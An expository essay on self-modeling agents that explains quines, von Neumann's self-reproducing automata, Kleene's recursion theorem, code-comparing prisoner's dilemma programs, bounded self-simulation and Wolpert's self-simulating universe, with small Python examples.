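# Quines, the recursion theorem and the limits of self-modeling agents

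## What would it mean for an agent to contain a model of itself?

The theory of self-modeling agents studies decision-making systems whose model of the world includes the system itself. A chess program does not need such a model, because the position on the board contains everything relevant to its next move. But a robot planning a week of work in a factory draws on the power supply and moves the stock around, so its forecast will be wrong if it leaves itself out. Logicians and computer scientists have studied an abstract form of this problem since the 1930s, with programs in place of robots.

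Two bodies of results dominate the subject. One grew from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 and which concerns programs that compute with their own text. The other consists of diagonal arguments, which construct something that is not on a given list by making it differ from each item at the point where that item is applied to itself. Georg Cantor used the technique in set theory, and Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and William Lawvere later used it in logic, computing and category theory. People cite both sets of results for conclusions much looser than the theorems, such as that no mind could ever understand itself. Separating the sound conclusions from the loose ones takes a few concepts from computing and some care with the word "model".

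### Programs and their texts

A program is a finite set of rules for working on symbols, and its source code is the finite text that fully specifies it. Turing (1936) made both ideas exact in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that has a finite number of internal states and scans a paper tape one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

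The machine in Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square after each digit, and its table has only four lines. In state 1, on a blank square, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes to state 2; this is the first line. Turing wrote such lines in an alphabet of seven signs, with a state as D followed by a number of A's and a symbol as D followed by a number of C's. The first line becomes DADDCRDAA followed by a semicolon, and replacing each sign with a digit gives 3133253117. The four lines together make a 47-digit number. Anyone who has that number can rebuild the whole table, so it is the machine's source code.

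A program's text can be as short as 47 digits and still specify an infinite sequence. Different texts can also produce the same behavior because, as Turing pointed out, one can always add a line to a machine's table that the machine never uses. Questions about what a program does are therefore different from questions about its text.

Source code is text, so a program can take it as input. A universal machine is a program that can run any program when given that program's source code. Turing described how to get one. His construction starts with a device that has the rules of some machine M written inside it, and that carries out each step of M by looking up the rule that applies and writing down M's new state, tape and position. Replacing M's rules with another machine's makes the same device run that other machine. In symbols, if $\varphi_p(x)$ is the output of program number $p$ on input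 $x$, a universal machine is a program $U$ such that $U(p,x)=\varphi_p(x)$ for every $p$ and $x$.

A total function gives an answer on every input. A partial function may lack an answer on some inputs, and a program that computes it runs forever on those. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Turing machines as function computers*, gives doubling as an example of a total function (append a 0 to the binary numeral) and the base-2 logarithm as a partial one, because among whole numbers only the powers of 2 have a whole-number logarithm. A simple program for the logarithm of $x$ tries $n = 0, 1, 2$ and so on until $2^n = x$. It stops at 3 when $x$ is 8 but runs forever when $x$ is 6.

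The trouble generally comes from open-ended search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* starts with a class of functions whose computations always end, then obtains the partial ones by allowing an unlimited search for the smallest number that passes a mechanical test. A programmer can easily repair the logarithm program by making it give up once $2^n$ exceeds $x$. Diagonal arguments settle, among other things, whether every such search can be repaired.

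In this literature, an agent is a program that takes in observations and outputs actions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) identifies the agent with a program number $p$, and its action in situation $x$ is $\varphi_p(x)$. Because an agent may run arbitrary code, with loops and calls to outside tools, the computation of $\varphi_p(x)$ may never halt, in which case the agent never acts.

### The map of England on English ground

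An old worry is that no agent could contain a complete model of itself. The model would be part of the agent, so a complete model would have to include a model of the model. That second model would have to contain a third, and so on without end.

The American philosopher Josiah Royce (1899) gave the best-known illustration of the worry in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. Suppose that someone levels a patch of ground in England and draws on it a map of England that is exact in every contour and marking, natural or artificial. The map is itself a marking on the surface of England, so it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a smaller one, and so on. Royce added that an observer who found a last map, with no further map inside it, would know that the map-maker had failed.

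Royce did not think this made the idea absurd. He conceded that nobody could physically make such a map and that it raised all the old problems about the infinite divisibility of matter and space. But he insisted that the endless series follows from one plan that anyone can understand, and that one could calculate the exact position of the point around which the shrinking maps would cluster. He also connected the map with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite system as one whose elements correspond one to one with the elements of a proper part of it. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because pairing each number with its double matches the entire series with the even numbers alone. Royce thought that the Self, in its complete expression, would also have to be infinite in this sense, but he expressly excluded our psychological life from one instant to the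 next.

Dedekind's definition gives a short proof that a finite agent cannot contain a complete part-for-part model of itself within only part of its memory. If the memory has 1,000 cells, the agent cannot set aside 400 of them as a picture that has a separate cell for each of the 1,000. The proof holds if a model must match its object part for part, as a map matches the ground. Turing's 47 digits specify a machine that covers an endless tape, but none of them stands for any particular square, so they are not a map in this sense.

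The same disagreement came up more than a century later on the web forum LessWrong. Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) asks how a reasoner could treat its own computations as processes in the world. Its toy agent, Cai, receives a sequence of colors and explains them by hypothesizing that it is a black tile at the center of a three-by-three grid. A single black tile could not do Cai's calculations, so the hypothesis leaves out nearly everything about Cai. A footnote calls this unsurprising because "an agent cannot explicitly represent itself in its totality", since it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on forever.

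One commenter argued that an agent's model can include an exact description of the agent by simple quining, and called the opposing claim "obviously false." A quine is a program that takes no input and outputs its own source code. Such programs are possible because a program can use the same text both as instructions and as data.

A second commenter objected that a quine prints only its source code and omits the registers, the contents of main memory and the voltages in the circuits. The first replied that every representation has to stop at some level, or it would have to go all the way down to quarks and leptons. The second then gave a better example, a neural network that fails to tell certain things apart. The code that defines the artificial neurons and the learning rule will probably not explain the failure, because the explanation lies in the trained network, which sits in memory.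 A program might take a snapshot of its memory and study that, but it would then be studying a past version of itself.

Someone defending the footnote returned to the map analogy, arguing that no region of a map can show the entire map in perfect detail. The inner map could be incomplete and show, for example, only the source code. Alternatively, the agent could build a perfect replica outside itself, which would cause no regress because the replica is not part of the agent. Another comment separated two abilities that the thread had conflated. An agent may be able to look up any small component of itself when needed, even if it cannot represent all its components at once.

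The footnote is correct about a part-for-part picture of the agent's whole present state, and the first commenter's reply is correct about the program's text. Neither addresses what the agent is supposed to do with its model.

### Four demands on one agent

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that one object is a model of another only for a particular user, and only to the extent that it helps that user answer the questions they care about. By this definition, "Does the agent contain a model of itself?" is incomplete until we specify which questions about itself the agent should be able to answer, and by when. Minsky also distinguishes between a machine having a full description of itself, using that description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation, and analyzing each step as it takes it.

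The results on self-reference call for a slightly different division. "Self-model" can mean any of these:

- Self-description: holding one's own complete source code.
- Self-simulation: running one's own source code step by step.
- Self-prediction: settling correctly, before acting, what one will do.
- Self-trust: proving that whatever one's own reasoning proves is true.

A toy agent with two buttons in front of it, left and right, shows how far apart these are. Its program has three lines:

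1. Copy this program's source code into memory.
2. Do something with the copy.
3. Press left.

If we accept line 1 for now and leave line 2 blank, the agent has a description of itself and nothing more. Its memory holds the program's entire text, including the words "Press left", but no part of the program ever reads it.

Now suppose line 2 is "Run the copy on a universal machine until it presses a button." The copy has the same three lines, so the simulated program also makes a copy and starts a universal machine to run it, and that third program does the same. This repeats Royce's series, with runs in place of maps. The text alone produced no such series, because stored text does not run. A proof that the agent can hold its source code therefore doesn't settle whether any arrangement lets the outermost program reach line 3. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang,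 Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction by defining introspection as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation, with an adequate description of itself as one ingredient.

An agent can predict its own action without simulating its full run. Suppose line 2 is "Write down the last word of the copy." The agent writes "left" and then presses left, so it has predicted its action correctly and in time without a universal machine. It doesn't even need its source code. If we delete line 1 and change line 2 to "Write 'left'", the prediction is still correct. The programmer supplied that answer, but it counts as a prediction because the definition requires only a correct answer before the act. This weak requirement is useful because a proof that an agent can't meet it would rule out lucky guesses as well as clever methods. A perfect simulation could fail as a prediction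 if it reached the button press no sooner than the agent did. Prediction is easy for this agent because line 3 ignores what line 2 wrote, and it is harder for an agent that consults its prediction before it acts.

Predicting one's own actions is different from trusting one's own reasoning. An agent would have self-trust if its own rules proved that, for every sentence $S$, if these rules prove $S$, then $S$ is true. Suppose one button opens a door and the other sets off an alarm. The agent searches for a proof that the left button opens the door, and presses left if it finds one. It could foresee with certainty that it will find the proof and press left, and the alarm could still go off because its rules were faulty. Conversely, an agent that had somehow established that its rules never prove a falsehood might still be unable to tell which button it will press, or whether it will press one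 at all, because its search for a proof may never end.

An impossibility proof for one of the four demands therefore has to be checked separately against the others. If someone proved that no program can run its own code to the end before it acts, the agent that copies out its last word could still write "left" and press left. The commenter who called the regress claim obviously false had a good answer about self-description, but it doesn't settle the other three demands.

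All four come up again when the agent models a world that includes it. An exact description of the factory includes the robot's program, an exact simulation of the factory runs that program, and a forecast of tomorrow's stock depends on what the robot will do tonight. Which of the four can such an agent have? Which assumption does each impossibility proof depend on, and what becomes possible for an agent that drops it?

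## How can a program contain its own complete source code?

The toy agent with two buttons began with the line "Copy this program's source code into memory." On an ordinary computer, a program could do this by opening the file that holds its code, but only because the operating system keeps that file. An agent without such help has to construct its source code from what the code itself contains, which looks impossible for the same reason that Royce's map never ends.

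The obvious way for a program to print a text is to include it between quotation marks. In Python, `print('hello')` prints hello. A program of this form is always longer than its output, because the nine characters in `print('` and `')` aren't printed, so it can't print itself. Putting the whole program between the quotation marks makes a longer program, which again prints only the part between the marks.

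### A text with a gap in it

A quine avoids this by storing a text that is incomplete in one place. This one follows an example in the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes:

```python
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The first line stores a 20-character text under the name `t`. The `\n` stands for a line break, so the text has two lines, `t = %r` and `print(t %% t)`. These look almost like the program. The main difference is the `%r`, which marks a gap where the program has a quoted text.

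The second line computes `t % t` and prints the result. In Python, a percent sign between a text and a value means "fill the gap in the text on the left with the value on the right." Here the same text stands on both sides, and Python works through the left-hand one from the beginning:

1. It writes `t = ` unchanged.
2. It reaches `%r` and writes the right-hand text there, in quotation marks and with the line break spelled `\n`. This takes 23 characters.
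3. It writes a line break and then `print(t % t)`, because a doubled percent sign in a template stands for a single one.

The 20 characters of the template lose the two of `%r`, gain 23 and lose one percent sign, which makes 40. Those 40 characters are the program. (Python also prints a line break at the end, so the file has to end with one.)

The regress stops because the stored text has a gap, marked `%r`, where a copy of itself belongs. Python treats the text to the left of the percent sign as instructions and acts on every mark in it. It treats the same text on the right as data and copies it without acting on any marks, so the `%r` inside the copy remains a `%r`. If Python tried to fill that gap too, it would need another copy with another gap, and the regress would continue.

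According to Arbital's *Quine*, Douglas Hofstadter named these programs after the logician W. V. O. Quine, in connection with English phrases built the same way: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. The phrase appears first in quotation marks, as the subject of the sentence, and then without them, as the predicate.

### The machine and its blueprint

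The mathematician John von Neumann faced the same problem with machines instead of texts. In lectures at Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he imagined an automaton that floats among spare parts and assembles other automata from them. Experience with machine tools suggested that it could not assemble one like itself. A machine that builds another must contain a complete plan of it and the rules for carrying out the plan, so one would expect every machine to be more complicated than the machines it builds.

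Von Neumann's design has three units and a blueprint, which is a chain of parts that encodes a description of some machine X.

- The constructor A reads the blueprint of any machine X and builds X, using up the blueprint as it goes.
- The copier B turns one blueprint into two, whatever the blueprint describes.
- The controller C makes B copy the blueprint, makes A build X from one of the copies, ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

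Now suppose that X is the combination A + B + C. When started with its own blueprint attached, this machine builds a second A + B + C with a copy of the blueprint attached, which can then do the same. Von Neumann anticipated the objection that he had assumed what he wanted to build, and answered, "This is not a vicious circle." He had specified A, B and C to work for any X before he chose a particular one, so X can be a machine that includes them.

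He later worked on a version in which automata occupy cells of an endless grid, where the old worry can be put in numbers. To describe an automaton that fills a rectangle of $\alpha$ by $\beta$ cells, he listed the state of every cell, added six numbers for size and position, and separated the entries with punctuation. The description takes up at least $2\alpha\beta + 12$ cells, so no automaton can keep a description of this kind inside its own rectangle. A 10-by-10 automaton, for example, has 100 cells, but its description needs at least 212.

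Von Neumann solved this problem by putting the blueprint next to the machine and having it describe only the machine. A copier then duplicates the blueprint. The copier has a fixed size but can copy a blueprint of any length, and he singled out this copying as the essential step. The blueprint has the same two roles as the text in the quine, because the constructor follows it and the copier reproduces it without following it. Zhang and colleagues match the pieces, with Python's template-filling expression as the constructor and the `%r` as the copier.

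The design can also include any further machine D. If the blueprint describes A + B + C + D, each offspring has a D as well. Programs can likewise do other work besides reproducing themselves, as Kleene had proved eleven years before the Illinois lectures.

### Kleene's theorem and its proof

The proof uses a simpler result, the s-m-n theorem. Take a program with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and suppose that $x$ is going to be 5. A programmer can delete the instruction that reads $x$ and write "x = 5" in its place, which leaves a program with the single input $y$. According to the s-m-n theorem, a program can do this editing for every program and every value. If $\varphi_p(x,y)$ is the output of program $p$ on inputs $x$ and $y$, there is a total computable function $s$ such that

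$$\varphi_{s(p,x)}(y) \simeq \varphi_p(x,y) \quad \text{for all } p, x, y.$$

Here $s(p,x)$ is the text of the edited program, and $\simeq$ means that both sides give the same answer or both run forever. The function $s$ is total because it only edits text, which always finishes even if the program would run forever. The name comes from the general case, in which $s$ fixes $m$ inputs and leaves $n$ open.

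Kleene's recursion theorem is as follows. For every partial computable function $g(x,y)$ there is a program $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e(y) \simeq g(e,y) \quad \text{for all } y.$$

The function $g$ represents a task that takes a program's text $x$ and an ordinary input $y$. The theorem provides a program $e$ that performs this task on its own text, given only $y$ as input.

To prove it, let $h(x,y) = g(s(x,x),\,y)$. Computing $h$ means taking the program $x$, fixing its first input to be its own text, and handing the resulting text to the task $g$ together with $y$. Each step is computable, so some program computes $h$. Call that program $d$ and let $e = s(d,d)$. Then

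$$\varphi_e(y) = \varphi_{s(d,d)}(y) \simeq \varphi_d(d,y) \simeq g(s(d,d),\,y) = g(e,y).$$

The equalities at the two ends hold because $e = s(d,d)$ by definition. The first $\simeq$ follows from the s-m-n theorem with $d$ in both places, and the second from what $d$ computes.

The quine performs the same step with the expression `t % t`, which corresponds to $s(x,x)$ because it replaces the placeholder in a text with the text itself.

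Moschovakis recounts in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (2010) that Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines of his 1938 paper, without naming it. When students later asked how he had found the proof, Kleene said he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem.

The proof edits texts and chains computations together without ever running a program from its text, so it doesn't need a universal program, as Jones (2013) points out in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*. Jones did the whole construction in TINY, a small language with no tests or loops. Every TINY program stops after a fixed number of steps, and the language is too weak for a universal program, but a TINY program can still assemble its complete text and store it in a variable. Self-description therefore takes much less computing power than self-simulation. An agent can have its whole source code in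 memory even if it can't run arbitrary programs or repeat an instruction.

A program takes some time to build its own text. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, warns that we can pretend a machine starts with its own description on its tape, but it actually spends the first part of its run obtaining that description. In Jones's experiments with a different small language, a small program took 20,000 to 40,000 steps of preparation before it did anything with its input.

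### Rogers's version

The logician Hartley Rogers gave the theorem a second form, which concerns transformations of programs. Let $f$ be a total computable function that turns every program into some program, for example by deleting lines or swapping instructions. Then there is a program $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e(y) \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}(y) \quad \text{for all } y.$$

So every such transformation leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged. People call $e$ a fixed point of $f$, although the term ordinarily means a value that a function maps to itself. Here the texts $e$ and $f(e)$ can be quite different, as long as the two programs behave the same way.

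Suppose $f$ changes each program so that it adds 1 to its answer just before it stops. A fixed point of $f$ can't stop on any input, because its answer would have to equal itself plus 1. A program that runs forever on every input is a fixed point, because it never reaches the addition. If every program had to stop on every input, $f$ would be a counterexample to the theorem.

Fenner derives each version from the other. To get Rogers's from Kleene's, let $g(x,y)$ be the result of computing the program $f(x)$ and running it on $y$. Kleene's theorem gives an $e$ with $\varphi_e(y) \simeq g(e,y) \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}(y)$. This direction needs a universal program to run $f(x)$ from its text.

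For the other direction, let $c$ be a program that computes an arbitrary task $g$, and let $f(x) = s(c,x)$, the program for $g$ with its first input fixed at $x$. Rogers's theorem gives an $e$ that behaves like $s(c,e)$, so $e$ computes $g(e,y)$ on input $y$.

In a general-purpose language the two versions are therefore equivalent, and writers often don't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, state Rogers's version under Kleene's name. The equivalence fails in languages like TINY, where the derivation that needs a universal program is unavailable. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) reports that Samuel Moelius compared the formulations at length in his thesis and concluded that Kleene's is more natural and general.

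### What a program can do with its own text

The task $g$ in Kleene's theorem can be anything computable. If $g(x,y) = x$, the theorem gives a program that prints its own text. If $g(x,y)$ is the length of $x$, it gives a program that prints its own length. The quine needs only a small change to do this:

```python
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

The second line puts the program's complete text into the variable `me`, and the third prints the number of characters in it. The program prints 67, its length without the line break at the end of the file. Any other computation on `me` could replace the third line, as long as the template changes to match. For example, the program could count its vowels or translate itself into another programming language.

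Fenner uses a program's access to its own length to prove that no program can shrink every program to its shortest equivalent. If such a shrinker existed, one could write a program R that applies it to one program after another until it gets a result longer than R, and then runs that result on R's own input. R will eventually find one, because there are infinitely many different program behaviors and only finitely many programs no longer than R. But R then behaves exactly like the result while being shorter, so the result wasn't the shortest equivalent, and the shrinker can't exist.

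Kleene's theorem applies only to computable operations. A program can compute from its own text whatever some program could compute given that text as input. Having the text doesn't make an uncomputable question computable, and some questions about what a program will do are uncomputable.

### Players that compare code

A program can also compare its own text with another text. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if $x = y$ and 0 otherwise. The resulting program outputs 1 on its own source code and 0 on every other input. Game theorists have used such programs in the prisoner's dilemma.

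In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so the standard analysis of a single round ends in mutual defection.

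Howard imagined a tournament in which each computer program receives its opponent's source code as data, following Ken Binmore's idea of players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. If two programs try to simulate each other, neither simulation ends. Howard's MIRROR program instead compares its opponent's program with its own, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise.

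To show that MIRROR is possible, Howard published a 37-line BASIC program that recognizes its own listing. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 are data lines containing the text of the first 18, and the last line marks the end. The program goes through the stored text twice, first to check that the opponent's opening lines match it, and then to check that the opponent's data lines match the same text with the word DATA in front. This is the quine's method again, although the program never prints its listing.

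In a tournament with five MIRROR programs and five that always defect, each program plays nine games. Every defector gets 1 point per game, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 points from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

Tennenholtz (2004) generalized the idea in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, and a computer runs the programs together, allowing them to read one another. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalizing it.

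Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two players' programs are the same text, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each gets 2. If one player switches to any other text, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The program doesn't need a quine, because Tennenholtz's programming language has built-in names for the players' programs. Howard's listing shows that a program can make the comparison without those names.

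The same device works in other games. Tennenholtz proved that in any game the players can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each of them at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimize their payoff. The players all submit the same program, which plays each player's part in the outcome and punishes any player whose program text differs.

The weakness is that two programs count as the same only if their text matches character for character. Suppose that two programmers both write MIRROR players, and one adds a comma to a comment, which doesn't change what the program does. Each program finds that the other's text differs from its own and defects, so they get 1 each, although both would have cooperated with exact copies of themselves. Howard showed this by adding spaces to one line of the BASIC program and changing its data line to match. The result is a new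 type that cooperates with its own kind and defects against the original.

The programmer must change the stored text to match the instruction. If only the instruction changed, the altered program would still recognize the original listing instead of its own. It would then cooperate with the original program, which would defect against it.

Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the game, so that programs could differ elsewhere. Comparing behavior rather than text would allow even more variation, but no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead bases cooperation on what players can prove about each other.

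### The running program

An agent can contain its complete source code without contradicting the argument that a finite agent can't contain a complete part-for-part model of itself, because the source code is only part of the agent. Suppose an agent has 1,000 memory cells and its source code fills 400 of them. After it builds a copy of the source code in another 400, it still has 200 left. The copy describes the program's 400 cells part for part, but not all 1,000 cells of memory. It doesn't have to describe itself, because the program contains a rule for making the copy rather than the copy. The regress begins only if the model also has to include the finished copy.

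The University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference* illustrates the other solution from the LessWrong thread, which is to put the copy outside the agent. In its example, a robot with a transparent front stands before a mirror, reads its own mechanism in the reflection and copies it onto a board beside the robot.

This settles the question for source code, but it doesn't answer the objection from the LessWrong thread that a running program also has registers, main memory and perhaps learned weights, which its source code leaves out.

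Von Neumann kept descriptions separate from running machines because copying a machine directly could change it. The copier would have to probe each cell to see how it reacts, and in an active machine one probe might set off other parts. He called such originals "live and reactive" and preferred to copy a description, which doesn't react to being read. He also thought it very likely that a machine able to copy others without a description would lead to logical contradictions, though he didn't prove this.

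A program can still describe its whole running state compactly. If the program is deterministic, its source code $e$, its input $y$ and a step number $n$ together determine the contents of every register and memory cell at step $n$. The program can build its own text, write down $e$, $y$ and the number 1,000,000, and idle until that step. Its memory then contains a note that exactly specifies the whole memory, including the note itself. This doesn't conflict with the part-for-part argument, because the note has no separate part for each cell. (An agent that keeps receiving observations would need a record of them in place of $y$.) But to find out from the note what cell 17 contains, the program would generally have to work through the run that led there.

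Learned weights are the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. Howard counted any stored data that a program uses as part of the program. If we treat weights the same way, Kleene's theorem applies to the code and weights together, so there is a program that contains the network and can compute anything computable about those weights. But that program is built for the purpose, and the theorem doesn't imply that a network trained in the usual way has any access to its own weights. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about language models. For complete access to itself, a model without surrounding software would need a description that covers its parameters and the machinery that runs them, though not necessarily a literal copy of every weight. They found no evidence that current models have this access.

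An engineer could provide this access by putting the network inside a program built as in Kleene's proof, which would require storing the weights a second time as text. If the network keeps learning, that text will still describe the weights it had when the program was built, so the program will have to read the current ones from its memory.

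## Can a program, or a world, run an exact simulation of itself?

The toy agent with two buttons was supposed to run a copy of itself until the copy pressed a button, and only then press left. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2026) present the two things it needs, a universal machine and a function called `my_source()`, which a programmer can add to any program to return that program's source code. A program can then simulate itself with one line, `run(my_source())`.

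The recursion theorem doesn't settle what this line does. Let the task $g(x,y)$ be to run program $x$ on input $y$, so that $g(x,y) \simeq \varphi_x(y)$. The theorem provides a program $e$ with

$$\varphi_e(y) \simeq g(e,y) \simeq \varphi_e(y),$$

and every program satisfies that equation. To find out what the self-simulating program does, we have to count its steps.

### The step count

Suppose the program halts after $T$ steps. It spends at least one step building its own text, then simulates its entire run. The universal machine takes at least one step to simulate each of the run's $T$ steps, so the program takes at least $T + 1$ steps in total, which is a contradiction. The program therefore never halts, and the toy agent never presses a button.

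The same inequality follows if the program does any other extra work instead of building its text. It would hold, for example, if a program started with its text in memory, simulated its whole run and then wrote down the result. In an exercise in *Reflective 1#*, an online text about a small programming language, the extra work is one instruction placed in front of a universal program. The exercise assumes that the universal program never takes fewer steps than the program it runs. Faster hardware doesn't help, because the argument is about the number of steps, not how long each one takes.

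Akl (2020), in *A Map of England, the Simulator Simulated, and Nonuniversality in Computation*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the regress, namely that no universal computer exists. Akl starts from Royce's map and has a universal computer $U$ simulate some computation $C$ that ends. If $U$ is universal, it should also be able to simulate itself doing this. Akl expands that into $U$ simulating itself simulating itself, without end.

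The expansion doesn't distinguish between simulating another run of $U$ and simulating the current one. Suppose that $C$ takes 10 steps and that $U$ needs 10 steps to simulate each of them. Then $U$ runs $C$ in 100 steps, and a second copy of $U$, given the texts of $U$ and $C$, simulates those 100 steps in 1,000 and halts. The series becomes endless only if $U$ has to simulate its own current run. That run never ends, so $U$ makes no mistake by failing to halt. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) makes a similar distinction. A universal machine that receives its own text and an input $w$ computes what it would do given only $w$, which isn't what it is actually doing.

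The inequality also depends on the simulator working through every step. A universal machine only has to give the right outputs, and it may have a quicker way to get some of them. For example, we can add one exception to an ordinary universal machine. When it receives the text of the program "build your own text and run it on this machine", it outputs 7 at once. Kleene's theorem lets the machine contain the text it has to recognize. The self-simulating program now halts with output 7, so 7 is the correct output and the altered machine is still universal. If the exception were to output 8 instead, 8 would be correct.

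The step count therefore limits step-by-step simulation, but it doesn't rule out a program that determines its own output by a shortcut, like the agent that copied the last word of its text and then pressed left.

### Simulating only the beginning

A program can simulate the first $T$ steps of its own run and then stop. Zhang and colleagues credit this idea to Cutland's *Computability*, a textbook that calls it "introspection". The simulation always finishes because simulating a single step does. MIT's *Scheme Computability, Part II*, a set of course notes, makes this explicit by defining a step as one application of a rewriting rule and treating "do one step" as a total function on program texts. The introspective program applies that function a fixed number of times:

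```
state = start(my_source())
repeat 1,000 times:
    state = step(state)
```

Suppose building the text takes no time and simulating one step takes ten steps. After 10,000 steps, the program has simulated its first 1,000. The simulated memory is an exact copy of the program's real memory at step 1,000, when the program had simulated its first 100 steps. So the copy contains a smaller copy from step 100, which contains one from step 10, which contains one from step 1. The series stops there because at step 1 the program hadn't simulated anything yet. Royce thought a last map would show that the map-maker had failed, but here the last copy is accurate.

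Preparation makes the series shorter. If building the text takes 200 steps, the program at step 10,000 has spent 9,800 steps on simulation and has simulated itself up to step 980. At step 980 it had simulated itself up to step 78, and at step 78 it was still building its text.

Zhang and colleagues say that the limit $T$ is necessary because the recursion theorem wouldn't apply without it. But Kleene's version of the theorem covers partial functions too, so a program that simulates itself without a limit also exists. The limit ensures that the program finishes.

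A program that simulates its own current run with a slowdown only ever reaches its own past, which it could have recorded with less computation. Bounded simulation is more useful for runs on other inputs. The factory robot could run its code on an imagined morning when the conveyor belt has stopped, to find out what it would do. If it would need 1,000 steps to decide, the simulation takes 10,000. The code might respond to the imagined morning by imagining another one, and so on without end, but a limit on the number of simulated steps prevents that.

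### A program that revises itself

Zhang and colleagues use bounded self-simulation to construct a self-improving program. They add an evaluator that assesses the result of the simulated steps and a modifier that changes the source code to improve the assessment. Both must always finish. The combined procedure takes a program's text, simulates the program for at most $T$ steps, evaluates the result and outputs a revised text. By the recursion theorem, some program performs this procedure on its own text. Its output is a new program, which can revise itself in turn.

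They prove that programs of this form can reach any source code through a finite series of changes, including changes to the evaluator and the modifier. They also prove a partial converse: if a finite program can direct changes to every part of itself without outside help, it must contain a description of its whole body and an interpreter that reads the description. From this they conjecture that there is a threshold below which no system can keep improving itself. The condition "without outside help" is important because most software that edits software reads the code from a file, so it doesn't need the internal description.

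The theorems don't guarantee that the changes are improvements, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether they are. The time limit can also cause a good change to be rejected. Suppose that $T$ is 1,000 and a change takes 2,000 steps to set up but then doubles the speed of everything that follows. The simulation ends before the setup does, so an evaluator that counts finished work will reject the change. The program may compute $T$ as it runs instead of fixing it in advance, but it still has to stop the simulation at some point.

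In their assessment, current language models don't meet the conditions. A model's weights are far too large to fit into the text it can process at one time. A model that reasons in writing does work repeatedly on its own output, but this doesn't simulate the network that produces it.

### A world that contains its own simulator

An exact simulation of a world has to include the computer running the simulation, if that computer is in the world. Wolpert studied this case in a paper published in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in December 2025, which he revised in March 2026. He starts from the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a computation on someone else's computer, and asks whether the computer could instead be our own.

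His universes consist of a computer and its environment. Time passes in steps, and the laws are deterministic. The environment has a finite number of states, but the computer can add any finite amount of memory whenever it needs more. If the environment starts in state $w$ and the computer starts with program $n$, a function $g(t,w,n)$ gives the state of both at step $t$. Wolpert's result needs two conditions:

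- **Computable laws.** Some program computes $g$. Wolpert calls this the physical Church–Turing thesis. (Some physicists have used Gödel's theorems to argue that our universe doesn't satisfy it.)
- **A universal computer in the world.** Any program will run on the world's computer if the computer starts in the right state. Wolpert calls this the reverse thesis. He needs a strict form of it, in which the computer starts with only the program and then reads the state of the environment.

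It might seem that no world could satisfy both, because the computer would have to simulate itself and everything around it, and so would have to be more powerful than it is. There is also a practical puzzle in writing the program. The programmer has to specify the world's starting state, which includes the unfinished program itself.

Kleene's theorem solves the puzzle. Choose a future time $\Delta t$, say 1,000 steps from the start. Now consider the task of computing $g(\Delta t, w, x)$, the state the world will be in at $\Delta t$ if its computer starts with program $x$ and its environment in state $w$. This is computable because the laws are, so there is a program $n^*$ such that

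$$\varphi_{n^*}(w) = g(\Delta t, w, n^*) \quad \text{for all } w.$$

The output of $n^*$ is the state that the whole world would reach at $\Delta t$ if $n^*$ were the program on its computer. That computer can run any program, so the programmer can load $n^*$ onto it. The output then describes the actual world, including the computer partway through its calculation. Since $g$ is defined for every input, $n^*$ halts on every input. Wolpert calls this special case the total recursion theorem.

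This is his self-simulation lemma. For every $\Delta t$ there is a program that halts with the complete state of its own world at time $\Delta t$, whatever state the environment started in. The number $\Delta t$ is part of the program, so simulating a different time generally takes a different program.

The simulation always finishes later than $\Delta t$. Wolpert requires the computer to stop with only the answer in its memory and to stay that way. If it had finished by $\Delta t$, its memory at $\Delta t$ would be the answer, and the answer would have to describe both the environment and that same memory:

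$$n_{\Delta t} = \langle w_{\Delta t}, n_{\Delta t} \rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for a written description of the pair, which is longer than the description of the memory alone. The memory's contents would therefore have to be longer than themselves, so the computer can't have finished by then.

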